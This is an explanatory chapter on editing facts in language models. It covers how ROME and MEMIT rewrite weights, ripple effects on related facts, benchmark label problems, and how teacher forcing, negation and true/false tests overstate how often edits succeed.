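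Some features correspond to whether the model recognises a name, rather than to a particular fact or entity. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) identified such features by looking for large differences in how often each feature was active for entities the model knows, such as Harry Potter, and for invented names, such as Jaime Vasquez. They trained models to treat a known person, such as Stephen King, more like an unknown one. This affects many facts about King at once, so it can't remove only one of them.

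### When one edit damages a shared structure

Even if a fact can be located inside a model, its location may be part of a larger structure. In some models, for example, the internal states for the twelve months form a ring, with December next to January. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to such a ring when someone edits a fact about one of its members.

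In one study, researchers invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three circular orders. Each fact identified the entity one to four places before or after another in one of the orders. A small two-layer transformer learned these facts, and its internal states also formed rings. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false fact that moved an entity's neighbour by one to four places.

To measure the damage, they calculated the distances between all pairs of entities inside the model, before and after the edit:

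*R* = ‖*D*<sub>after</sub> − *D*<sub>before</sub>‖ / ‖*D*<sub>before</sub>‖

Each *D* is a matrix of distances, and ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *R* is zero if all distances stay the same. The table shows average results for facts from an order that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| How far the edit moved the neighbour | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | *R* |
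|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 places | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 places | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Changing one triple could therefore destroy most of what the model knew, including facts that didn't depend on that triple. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Nishi and colleagues call this damage "representation shattering".

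They found a milder version in Llama 3 8B after editing the model to give wrong answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", replacing September with August, July or June. The further the new answer was from the right one, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. This took 36 edits, made in batches with a different method, so it doesn't show that a single edit would do similar damage in a model of that size.

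A developer who edits one item in an ordered series, such as the months or the generations of Camila's family, should test the rest of the series and some unrelated facts. This matters most when the new answer is far from the old one.

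## Changing one fact and tracing what follows

Suppose a developer wants a model to name Pedro instead of Xavier as Camila's husband. The best-known editing methods change a small part of the weights in one calculation, and the model then nearly always completes "Camila's husband is" with "Pedro". The effect on other facts is much less reliable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed along with an edit did change, but the edit also disturbed 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same.

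### How ROME rewrites a triple

Many editing methods, known as locate-then-edit methods, pick a part of the model that seems to matter for recalling facts and change the weights there. The standard example is ROME, which Meng and colleagues based on their causal tracing results.

ROME treats the second weight matrix, *W*, in one MLP layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at one token, and multiplying it by *W* gives the value, the layer's output.

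To edit the fact about Camila's marriage, a program first computes her key, *k*. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Camila" and averages the neurons' activations at the last token of her name.

The program then searches for a value *v* that will produce the new answer. It keeps the weights fixed and varies the layer's output at that token until the model completes "Camila's husband is" with "Pedro". The search also penalises any output that changes how the model completes "Camila is a", so that the model still treats her as the same kind of thing.

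Finally, the program changes *W* so that Camila's key leads to the new value:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)

Here *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Of the many matrices that would turn *k* into *v*, this one has the smallest total squared error on the pairs the layer already stores. The added term is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, called a rank-one matrix, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name.

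The formula also shows what the edit does to everything else. For any other key *x*, the layer's output changes by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*x*) / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)

The fraction measures how much *x* overlaps with Camila's key, and it is 1 for her own key. If the overlap for another woman's name is 0.3, the layer adds 30% of Camila's change whenever the model processes that name. This may be too little to alter any answer, but a rank-one edit leaves other facts completely untouched only if their keys have no overlap with the edited one.

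### What counts as the address

In an edit request, the subject and relation work like an address, (Camila, husband), and the object like the content stored there. MEMIT, a later version of ROME that edits many facts at once, doesn't allow two requests in a batch to have the same subject and relation but different objects. This makes sense for husbands but is awkward for children, because a developer can't add both Ana and Luis as Camila's children in one batch.

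Inside the layer, however, the key depends only on the subject. When the model processes the last token of "Camila" in "Camila's husband is", it hasn't yet processed the word "husband". The key is therefore the same for "Camila's birthplace is", and the layer adds the new value there too. The relation affects the edit only through the search for *v*, which looks for a value that gives the right answer to one question about Camila and doesn't check her birthplace.

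*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models edited with MEMIT. When asked about a different relation of the same subject, the models ranked the newly inserted object above the correct answer in 70–75% of cases. For example, a model edited to link Camila to Pedro may give "Pedro" as her birthplace. The models made this kind of error in 18–21% of cases when asked about the same relation of a different subject.

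Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the two sentences have different subjects and so different keys. A developer who wants the model to name Camila as Pedro's wife has to make a second edit.

### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT because repeated ROME edits gradually ruin a model. MEMIT calculates one change to a layer for a whole batch:

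Δ = *RK*<sup>T</sup>(*C*<sub>0</sub> + *KK*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

*K* contains the keys of the edited subjects, and *R* contains the difference between each key's target value and its current value. *C*<sub>0</sub> represents the layer's existing keys, multiplied by a number the developer chooses. A larger number protects old facts better but makes new ones harder to insert. ROME forces the edited key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts small errors on both old and new facts.

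MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first finds the internal state that the last of these layers should produce. It then edits the layers in order. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, the next closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on, so that each layer contributes roughly equally.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy after 10,000 edits that inserted true facts. The unedited model already knew about a quarter of them.

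| Model | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

In the last column, which covers randomly chosen facts, MEMIT does almost no damage. Those facts are unlikely to involve an edited subject, though, and damage is most likely in facts that do.

### Six tests for one edit

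Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Other researchers also use the term for changes that should not have happened. Separating the two meanings is useful because an edit can miss required changes, cause unwanted ones, or both.

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of tests. Most can use the edit that makes Pedro the husband of Camila. Preservation needs a relation with several correct answers, so its row uses an edit that gives Camila a second child, Ana.

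| Test | What it checks | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule | Pedro's wife is | Camila |
| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | The job of Camila's husband is | Pedro's job |
| Compositionality II | The edit combined with a fact that leads to the subject | The husband of Wyatt's mother is | Pedro |
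| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | The husband of Cami is | Pedro |
| Preservation | Other correct answers for the same relation | The child of Camila who is not Ana is | Wyatt |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject | Camila's birthplace is | The same as before |

The first four check for changes that should happen, and the last two check for damage. For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles, and any relation not on the list should stay the same when a person's mother is changed. Such a list can't determine whether Wyatt is still Camila's child after she marries Pedro, because that depends on which background facts the editor holds fixed.

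### What RippleEdits found

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits based on 54 Wikidata relations. Half the edits insert facts that were new to Wikidata in 2022 or 2023. The other half insert false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. The average number of test questions per edit ranges from about 19 to 27, depending on the group. The tests go no further than two links from the edited fact.

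Cohen and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so low scores weren't simply due to missing knowledge. Even so, methods that change the weights averaged between 38% and 66%. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL, including MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

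| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

Aliases were much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. This suggests that the models already closely associated different names for the same person. Facts about popular entities were harder to update consistently. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random entities but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts that depend on them.

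Cohen and colleagues got their best results without changing the weights. They put the new fact in the prompt, such as "Imagine that Pedro would have been the husband of Camila", and then asked the test question. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. GPT-3, whose weights they couldn't access, averaged between 78% and 90% with this method.

A likely reason is that the model can use a fact in its prompt while it works on any part of the question. It can use the statement about Pedro in either direction, just as GPT-4 can reverse a sentence in its prompt but often not one it learned in training. ROME changes only what happens when the model processes Camila's name. The prompt also leaves stored facts about Camila's birthplace intact.

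Even with the edit in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31–69% on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined 49 times, compared with 28 for LLaMA. A prompt also affects only the conversation it appears in, and its advantage may shrink as the list of edits grows.

In at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the edited model gave a new wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown" instead of the old answer. A tester who checks only whether the old answer is gone would count these failures as successes.

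### MQuAKE and its labels

Zexuan Zhong and colleagues introduced another benchmark, MQuAKE, in 2023. It uses multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining several facts. "Where was Camila's husband born?" requires two facts: who her husband is and where he was born. After the edit, the right answer is Pedro's birthplace, even though the question doesn't name him.

Multi-hop questions are a good test of whether an edit has reached the rest of a model's knowledge, but their labels can become wrong when a model receives many edits at once. Suppose Camila's husband is Xavier, and one test case changes Xavier's birthplace to Lima and then asks where Camila's husband was born. The label is "Lima". Another test case makes Pedro her husband. If a tester applies both edits to the same model, the right answer to the first question becomes Pedro's birthplace, but the label is still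 "Lima", so a perfect editing method would be marked wrong.

A later audit found that conflicts between edits had corrupted many of MQuAKE's labels. MEMIT's ban on conflicting requests wouldn't prevent this, because the two edits in the example have different subjects and don't contradict each other. To correct the labels, the benchmark's makers have to work out each answer from all the edits the model has received. Scores based on the original labels are a poor guide to how well methods handle large batches, and they aren't directly comparable with scores based on corrected labels.

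### Wanted and unwanted changes in 2026

Huang and colleagues took edit requests from RippleEdits and built two lists for each. One contains facts that should change with the edit. If the US president changes from Biden to Trump, for example, the First Lady changes too. The other contains facts about the same subject that should stay the same, such as the capital and the currency. They then calculated

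wanted change = facts on the first list with the right new answer / all facts on the first list

unwanted change = facts on the second list that were right before the edit and wrong after it / all facts on the second list

| Method (GPT-J) | Wanted change | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
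| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

AlphaEdit did the most damage, although it was designed to protect existing knowledge. It restricts the weight change so that a large sample of stored keys keep their old values, but this does little to protect facts that share the edited subject's key.

Huang and colleagues chose the facts on the second list, all close neighbours of the edit, because they were easy to disturb. The 64.7% is therefore not an estimate for all of a model's knowledge. MEMIT's results show that edits disturb random facts much less.

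### Why the two kinds of change go together

Huang and colleagues argue that wanted and unwanted changes have the same source, a single weight update that acts on a whole neighbourhood of facts. They sorted the edits into three equal groups by how similar the keys were. Unwanted changes were more common when the edit's keys were more similar to those of the protected facts, and when the protected facts' keys lay close to one another. Wanted changes peaked at moderate similarity and could fall when keys were very similar but the facts needed different answers.

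Two keys of length 1 that point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, are only 0.2 apart. If their values have to be 1 apart, the matrix must stretch the difference between the keys fivefold. Stretching one direction so strongly may also change the values the matrix returns for other facts whose keys differ in that direction.

The evidence is correlational, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In their table, GLAME had both the most wanted changes and the fewest unwanted ones, so the two rates don't have to rise together.

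### Planning the whole neighbourhood

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), chooses new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, before it changes any weights. It minimises

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> −log P(new answer *i*) + *α* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 + *d<sub>i</sub>*)‖*v<sub>i</sub>* − *Wk<sub>i</sub>*‖² + *β* Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>*‖*v<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>j</sub>*‖²

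The first sum rewards values that produce the right new answers. The second penalises large changes, especially for facts whose keys are close to a protected one, with *d<sub>i</sub>* measuring that closeness. The last penalises giving very different values to keys that are close together, because *s<sub>ij</sub>* is large for such pairs. The developer sets *α* and *β* to balance the three sums.

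If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO refuses to make the edit. Otherwise it changes the weights with AlphaEdit's restricted update. Huang and colleagues applied 839 edits about popular entities to each model, in batches of ten. These are the results for LLaMA3 8B:

| Test | ROME | Best earlier method | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96.3% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
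| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Both kinds of composition | 37.3% | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Aliases | 58.2% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 36.1% | 49.7% | 63.8% |

JNO did worse on the edited fact itself, mostly because it refused 3.7% of the edits, and the refused edits still counted in the scores. When Huang and colleagues made it accept every edit, it scored 98.9% on the edited fact, but logical generalization fell from 72.1% to 66.4%. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few refusals, though one bad edit in a long sequence may also damage the edits around it.

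Removing the penalty on large changes mainly lowered scores on the tests for damage, with relation specificity falling by 16.3 points. Removing the last sum mainly lowered scores on the tests for wanted changes, by about 11 points each. The two problems can therefore be treated partly separately, even if they have a common source.

JNO requires a list of consequences in advance, derived from logical rules mined from Wikidata. The other methods in the comparison received the same lists, so the test is partly about whether a model can learn several related facts at once, and less about whether it can work out the consequences itself. Huang and colleagues note that no finite list guarantees the right answer for a consequence that isn't on it. When they replaced 30% of the listed facts with irrelevant ones, logical generalization fell to 64.8% and relation specificity to 63.9%.

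The three models are also small and old by late 2026 standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3 8B date from 2024.

### Newer models can work out consequences

Ye and colleagues applied classic editing methods to recent chat models and asked complex questions the way an ordinary user would. A high proportion of the answers reflected the edit, without special prompts or changes to the methods. They think a model that reasons well can recall the edited fact and combine it with others, so the edit doesn't have to store each consequence.

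Older tests gave models little chance to write out intermediate steps. Cohen and colleagues allowed at most 20 tokens for an answer. Another common test presents an unfinished sentence, such as one about the job of a man's father, and checks whether the model predicts the answer immediately, which leaves no room to write down the father's name first. The choice of scoring method can distort the results further.

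Ye and colleagues also explain why we shouldn't expect an edit to produce the right immediate answers about a fact's consequences. Two models can both complete "Camila's husband is" with "Pedro" but complete "Pedro's wife is" differently. Both satisfy the edit request, so the outcome depends on the editing method and on how the original model works. One solution is to include the consequences in the edit, as JNO does. Another is to rely on the model to reason from the edited fact when someone asks about them.

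Reasoning helps less when an edit damages other facts. A model that has lost Camila's birthplace can't work it out from her marriage.

### Predicting which facts will move

Checking every fact in a model after each edit is impossible, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which ones will change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used gradients. The gradient for an answer lists how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise the probability of that answer. Two facts are similar by this measure if their gradients point in similar directions:

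gradient similarity = cos(gradient for the edited fact, gradient for the other fact)

If two facts have similar gradients, a small change to the weights that affects one should affect the other too. Qin and colleagues tested this with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, and the correlation between gradient similarity and success on facts that should change reached 0.85. But the results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each. For facts that should stay the same, the researchers found no significant correlation.

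An edit can spread to a statement with a similar gradient and make that statement wrong. When researchers edited models to make Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the two statements were very similar. In a bilingual model, the gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost nothing in common, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other.

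Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a cheaper measure called CLaRE. The model reads a prompt about each fact, and a program compares its internal states at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that matter most for recalling facts:

CLaRE = cos(internal state for fact 1, internal state for fact 2)

CLaRE ran 2.7 times as fast as gradient similarity on average. It also stores only a few kilobytes per fact, whereas a full gradient takes up as much space as the model.

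Both measures were tested on 1,000 pairs of facts, each with one fact that was edited and one that the edit didn't target, using three models and five editing methods. The table gives the range of rank correlations between each measure and the size of the change.

| What changed | Gradient similarity | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.31–0.60 | 0.70–0.85 |
| The model's scores for all possible next tokens | 0.39–0.69 | 0.80–0.92 |

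These figures may be somewhat too high for everyday use because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations. A separate analysis of theirs gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3 in the second row. The lower figures for gradient similarity are compatible with Qin and colleagues' results because Qin and colleagues measured whether the right new answer became more likely, while Baser and colleagues measured any change, right or wrong.

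CLaRE also finds connections that a knowledge graph would miss. In GPT-J, the fact of Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one large cluster of similar facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. These figures measure similarity before any edit, not damage after one, and some of the similarity may come from prompts with the same wording.

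Editing one fact can damage unrelated ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that even the best existing method severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. They reduced the damage by about 55% by training the model again on the facts that had changed most. A more extreme case is the collapse of ordered structures, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering.

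These measures can help a developer decide which facts to check, but they can't show whether a fact should change. After an edit to Camila's marriage, Pedro's wife and Camila's birthplace may both score high, but only the first should change. Before editing, the developer should list which facts must change and which must stay, then use the scores to add facts that the edit is likely to change by mistake to the second list.

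## Judging whether an edit succeeded

An edited model may complete "Camila's husband is" with "Pedro" without having learned about the new marriage. The edit may only have linked the word "Pedro" to Camila's name and left the model's other answers about her marriage unchanged.

### Three scores

Most papers on editing report three scores. Efficacy, also called reliability, is the share of edits that work on the exact prompt used to make the edit. Generalization is the share that also work on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, or locality, is the share of questions about other facts that the edited model still answers as expected.

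Researchers differ on what it means for an edit to work. In a common version of efficacy, it works if

P(new answer | edit prompt) > P(old answer | edit prompt)

An edit that gives Pedro a probability of 2% and Xavier 1% therefore counts as a success, even though the model will almost always write something else. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used a stricter rule, which requires the model to produce the new answer exactly. For edits made to Qwen2.5 7B with a method called EMMET, efficacy on one dataset was 62.6% under the first rule and 10.8% under the second.

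### Teacher forcing

Many answers are several words long, so researchers also need a way to score the words after the first. Under teacher forcing, they give the model the correct earlier words of the answer, even if it would have written different ones, and check its prediction for the next word.

Suppose a developer tries to change Camila's birthplace to Salt Lake City, but the edit fails and the model would still answer "San Antonio". If each word is one token, teacher forcing gives this result:

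| What the model reads | Its next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Camila was born in | San | Salt |
| Camila was born in Salt | Lake | Lake |
| Camila was born in Salt Lake | City | City |

When the model is given the correct preceding words, it gets two of the three words in "Salt Lake City" right and scores 67%, because "Lake City" is easy to guess after "Salt" even without knowing anything about Camila. In free generation, the model continues from its own words, writes "San Antonio" and scores zero.

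Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the scoring rules matter. They collected 19,249 questions from three existing question sets, and used six editing methods to correct the ones that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got wrong. Each edit started from the original model. They scored the results in the way editing papers usually do, and again in a more realistic way, with free generation and a second model judging the whole answer. These are the results for Llama 2:

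| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

Averaged over all three models, the drop was almost the same, from 95.6% to 38.9%. Its size varied, though, and ROME's score for Llama 2 on CounterFact fell only from 99.6% to 83.6%.

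To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Their results can be arranged as a series of steps, each added to the ones before:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Free generation, cut off at the length of the right answer | 85.1% | 78.6% |
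| A judge model instead of the share of matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

In their published abstract, Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but the largest drop in this series comes from letting the model generate until it stops on its own. The two are related because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

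Many of the edited models produced the right answer and then kept generating text. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Such answers are of little use to a reader, but they show that the edit changed the start of the model's output. The 38.5% is therefore a fair estimate of how often the edited model was usable, but it probably underestimates how often the edit inserted the new fact.

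When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, average efficacy under realistic scoring fell sharply, to about 9%. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it scored no more than about 20% on unrelated questions with any of the three models.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap between efficacy measured with teacher forcing and efficacy measured with free generation. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% with free generation. Their own method, GLIME, which also trains the model to prefer good general responses over bad ones, scored 93.7% and 83.0%.

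### Adding "not"

A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine methods for this, all of which edit weights directly, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They also reversed the edit, using "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" as the prompt and "English" as the target, which gives four combinations of edit and question. The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the exact target word, as a range across the nine methods. High scores are good in the first two columns of figures and bad in the last two.

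| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 77–96% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78% | 59–74% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

On three of the four datasets, the models still gave the new answer for most edits when the prompt was negated with "not". They rarely did so on WikiCounterfact, so Liu, Xu and colleagues go too far in writing that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. By the looser rule that compares only the old and new answers, however, the models still preferred the new one in 76–81% of negated cases on WikiCounterfact.

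In the last column, the edit was that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, yet the model usually gave English as the answer afterwards. One reason is that these methods act at her name, which the model processes before the word "not".

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, such as adding a tiny amount of noise to an image of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon. Both methods search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and neither teaches the model when not to produce it. The researchers conclude that edits probably rely on shortcuts instead of meaning.

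### Do unedited models pass?

That conclusion depends on how models handle "not" before editing, and the tables in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* don't include an unedited model. Other studies show that unedited models also handle negation badly. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), researchers inserted negations into LAMA's test sentences by hand. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) cites this as early evidence that language models are insensitive to negation.

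Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added "not" or a similar expression. On unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", unedited Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in only 13.5% of cases and repeated it in the other 86.5%. It repeated its answer more often than edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to negated CounterFact prompts. Across all the text datasets in the study, Llama 3.1 changed its answer 28.9% of the time. Larger commercial models also often failed to change their answers. On a set of tests that included images, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer an average of 48.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60.3% of the time.

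*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six unedited open models on choices between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right on 92–97% of ordinary prompts and 45–58% of negated ones, with mistakes such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". In at least 95% of cases, "not" shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, but not always far enough for the model to choose it. Switching off some of the later attention layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

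The negation test is therefore much weaker evidence about editing than it first seems. A model that repeats "English" after "not" is treating the edited fact much as it treats facts from its ordinary training. Editing may still make the problem worse. Edited Llama 3 gave the new answer to 83–89% of negated questions from ZsRE, while unedited Llama 3.1 repeated its answer to about 57% of negated questions from another dataset, PopQA. The models and questions differ, so this is only a hint. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and edits are designed to make a model confident in the new answer.

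A fair test would use the same model and the same kind of prompt to compare how often the model completes "is not" with "French" before the edit and with "English" afterwards. Only the difference between these two rates would be due to editing.

### True or false?

In their other test, Liu, Xu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model to answer "True" or "False". The table shows the share of "True" answers across the nine methods.

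| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 46–77% | 27–37% |
| ZsRE | 60–71% | 46–55% |
| WikiCounterfact | 46–66% | 13–19% |
| MQuAKE | 16–34% | 12–74% |

These scores are mostly far below the efficacy scores. For example, MEMIT made Qwen produce the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits, but Qwen labeled only 37.3% of the matching statements true.

Two features of the scoring make the figures hard to interpret. Liu, Xu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since these don't show that the edit did anything. But they kept statements that the model switched from true to false, which lowers the scores somewhat. Scores can also be too high, because "True" is always the right answer and a damaged model that says "True" to everything would score 100%. This may explain why EMMET scored 74% with Qwen on MQuAKE,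 even though it had inserted the new answer for only 38.2% of the edits.

This test also needs a baseline, which is how often the unedited model labels its own original facts true. The large difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that some of the failures come from the model rather than the editing method. Still, if an edited model completes a sentence with the new fact and then labels the same sentence false, its developer can't say that the model has accepted the fact.

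### What specificity scores miss

Specificity scores have the opposite problem, in that they can stay almost the same while the model changes a good deal. One common test compares the model's answer about an unrelated fact with the dataset's answer. Another checks whether the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one. For instance, if a developer changes the employer the model gives for Mike's colleague, the model passes as long as it still gives Mike's real employer a higher probability than the new one, even if some third employer is now more probable than both.

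Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of the ZsRE questions used to test whether an edit preserves other facts. Unedited Llama 3 8B gave an answer consistent with the dataset's for only 33% of them. With teacher forcing, it scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't. The score is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model knows the facts it is tested on.

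They then varied the setting in MEMIT that protects existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000. As a better measure of the damage, they compared the model with itself. They took the *k* tokens it considered most likely at the end of each question, before and after the edits, and calculated

overlap = number of tokens on both lists / *k*

| Measure | Strongest protection | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|
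| CounterFact: prefers the right answer to the new one | 89.7% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact: overlap, *k* = 10 | 93.7% | 70.8% |
| ZsRE: teacher-forced accuracy | 39.4% | 42.9% |
| ZsRE: overlap, *k* = 1 | 82.6% | 29.4% |

On ZsRE, the usual score rose as protection weakened, and both figures are higher than the unedited model's 38.5%, but the overlap fell sharply. A paper that reports only the usual score could easily claim that its edits did almost no damage.

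The overlap covers only the first token of the answer, so it counts a harmless change of wording there as damage and misses a change later in the sentence. It also has to be read together with efficacy, because a method that does nothing has perfect overlap. WISE kept the same top token for 97.7% of unrelated CounterFact questions, but its efficacy was only 18.0%.

### Models that argue with the edit

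Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and teacher forcing skips that step. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests edits to models of this kind that also take images. In one example, the model received a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, together with an edit that identified the building as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model scored almost perfectly. When it wrote freely, it identified the library correctly, noted the contradiction and rejected the edit. The paper calls this spurious success.

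One study compared teacher-forced accuracy with "grounded success", its term for a correct answer accompanied by written reasoning that bases the answer on the edited fact. On Vision-R1, a reasoning model, the gap between the two measures ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the method and on whether the image contradicted the edit. On LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the gap was under 23 points.

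Not all of the gap comes from models rejecting the edit. Fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and WISE damaged Vision-R1 so badly that it never produced reasoning in the required format. Rejection is easier to see when researchers put the edit in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The model then kept to the format in 85.5% of cases. Grounded success on questions with a new photograph was 57.2% when the photograph was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it wasn't.

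Some of this arguably isn't failure. A model that is shown UNAM's library and doesn't call it an Oxford college is responding sensibly to the evidence. Under grounded success, a correct answer also doesn't count if the reasoning leaves out the edited fact, although someone who knows a fact often wouldn't mention it. For a text-only fact like Camila's marriage, a better sign of failure would be reasoning such as "Camila's husband is Xavier, but the expected answer seems to be Pedro".

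### Training on thousands of documents

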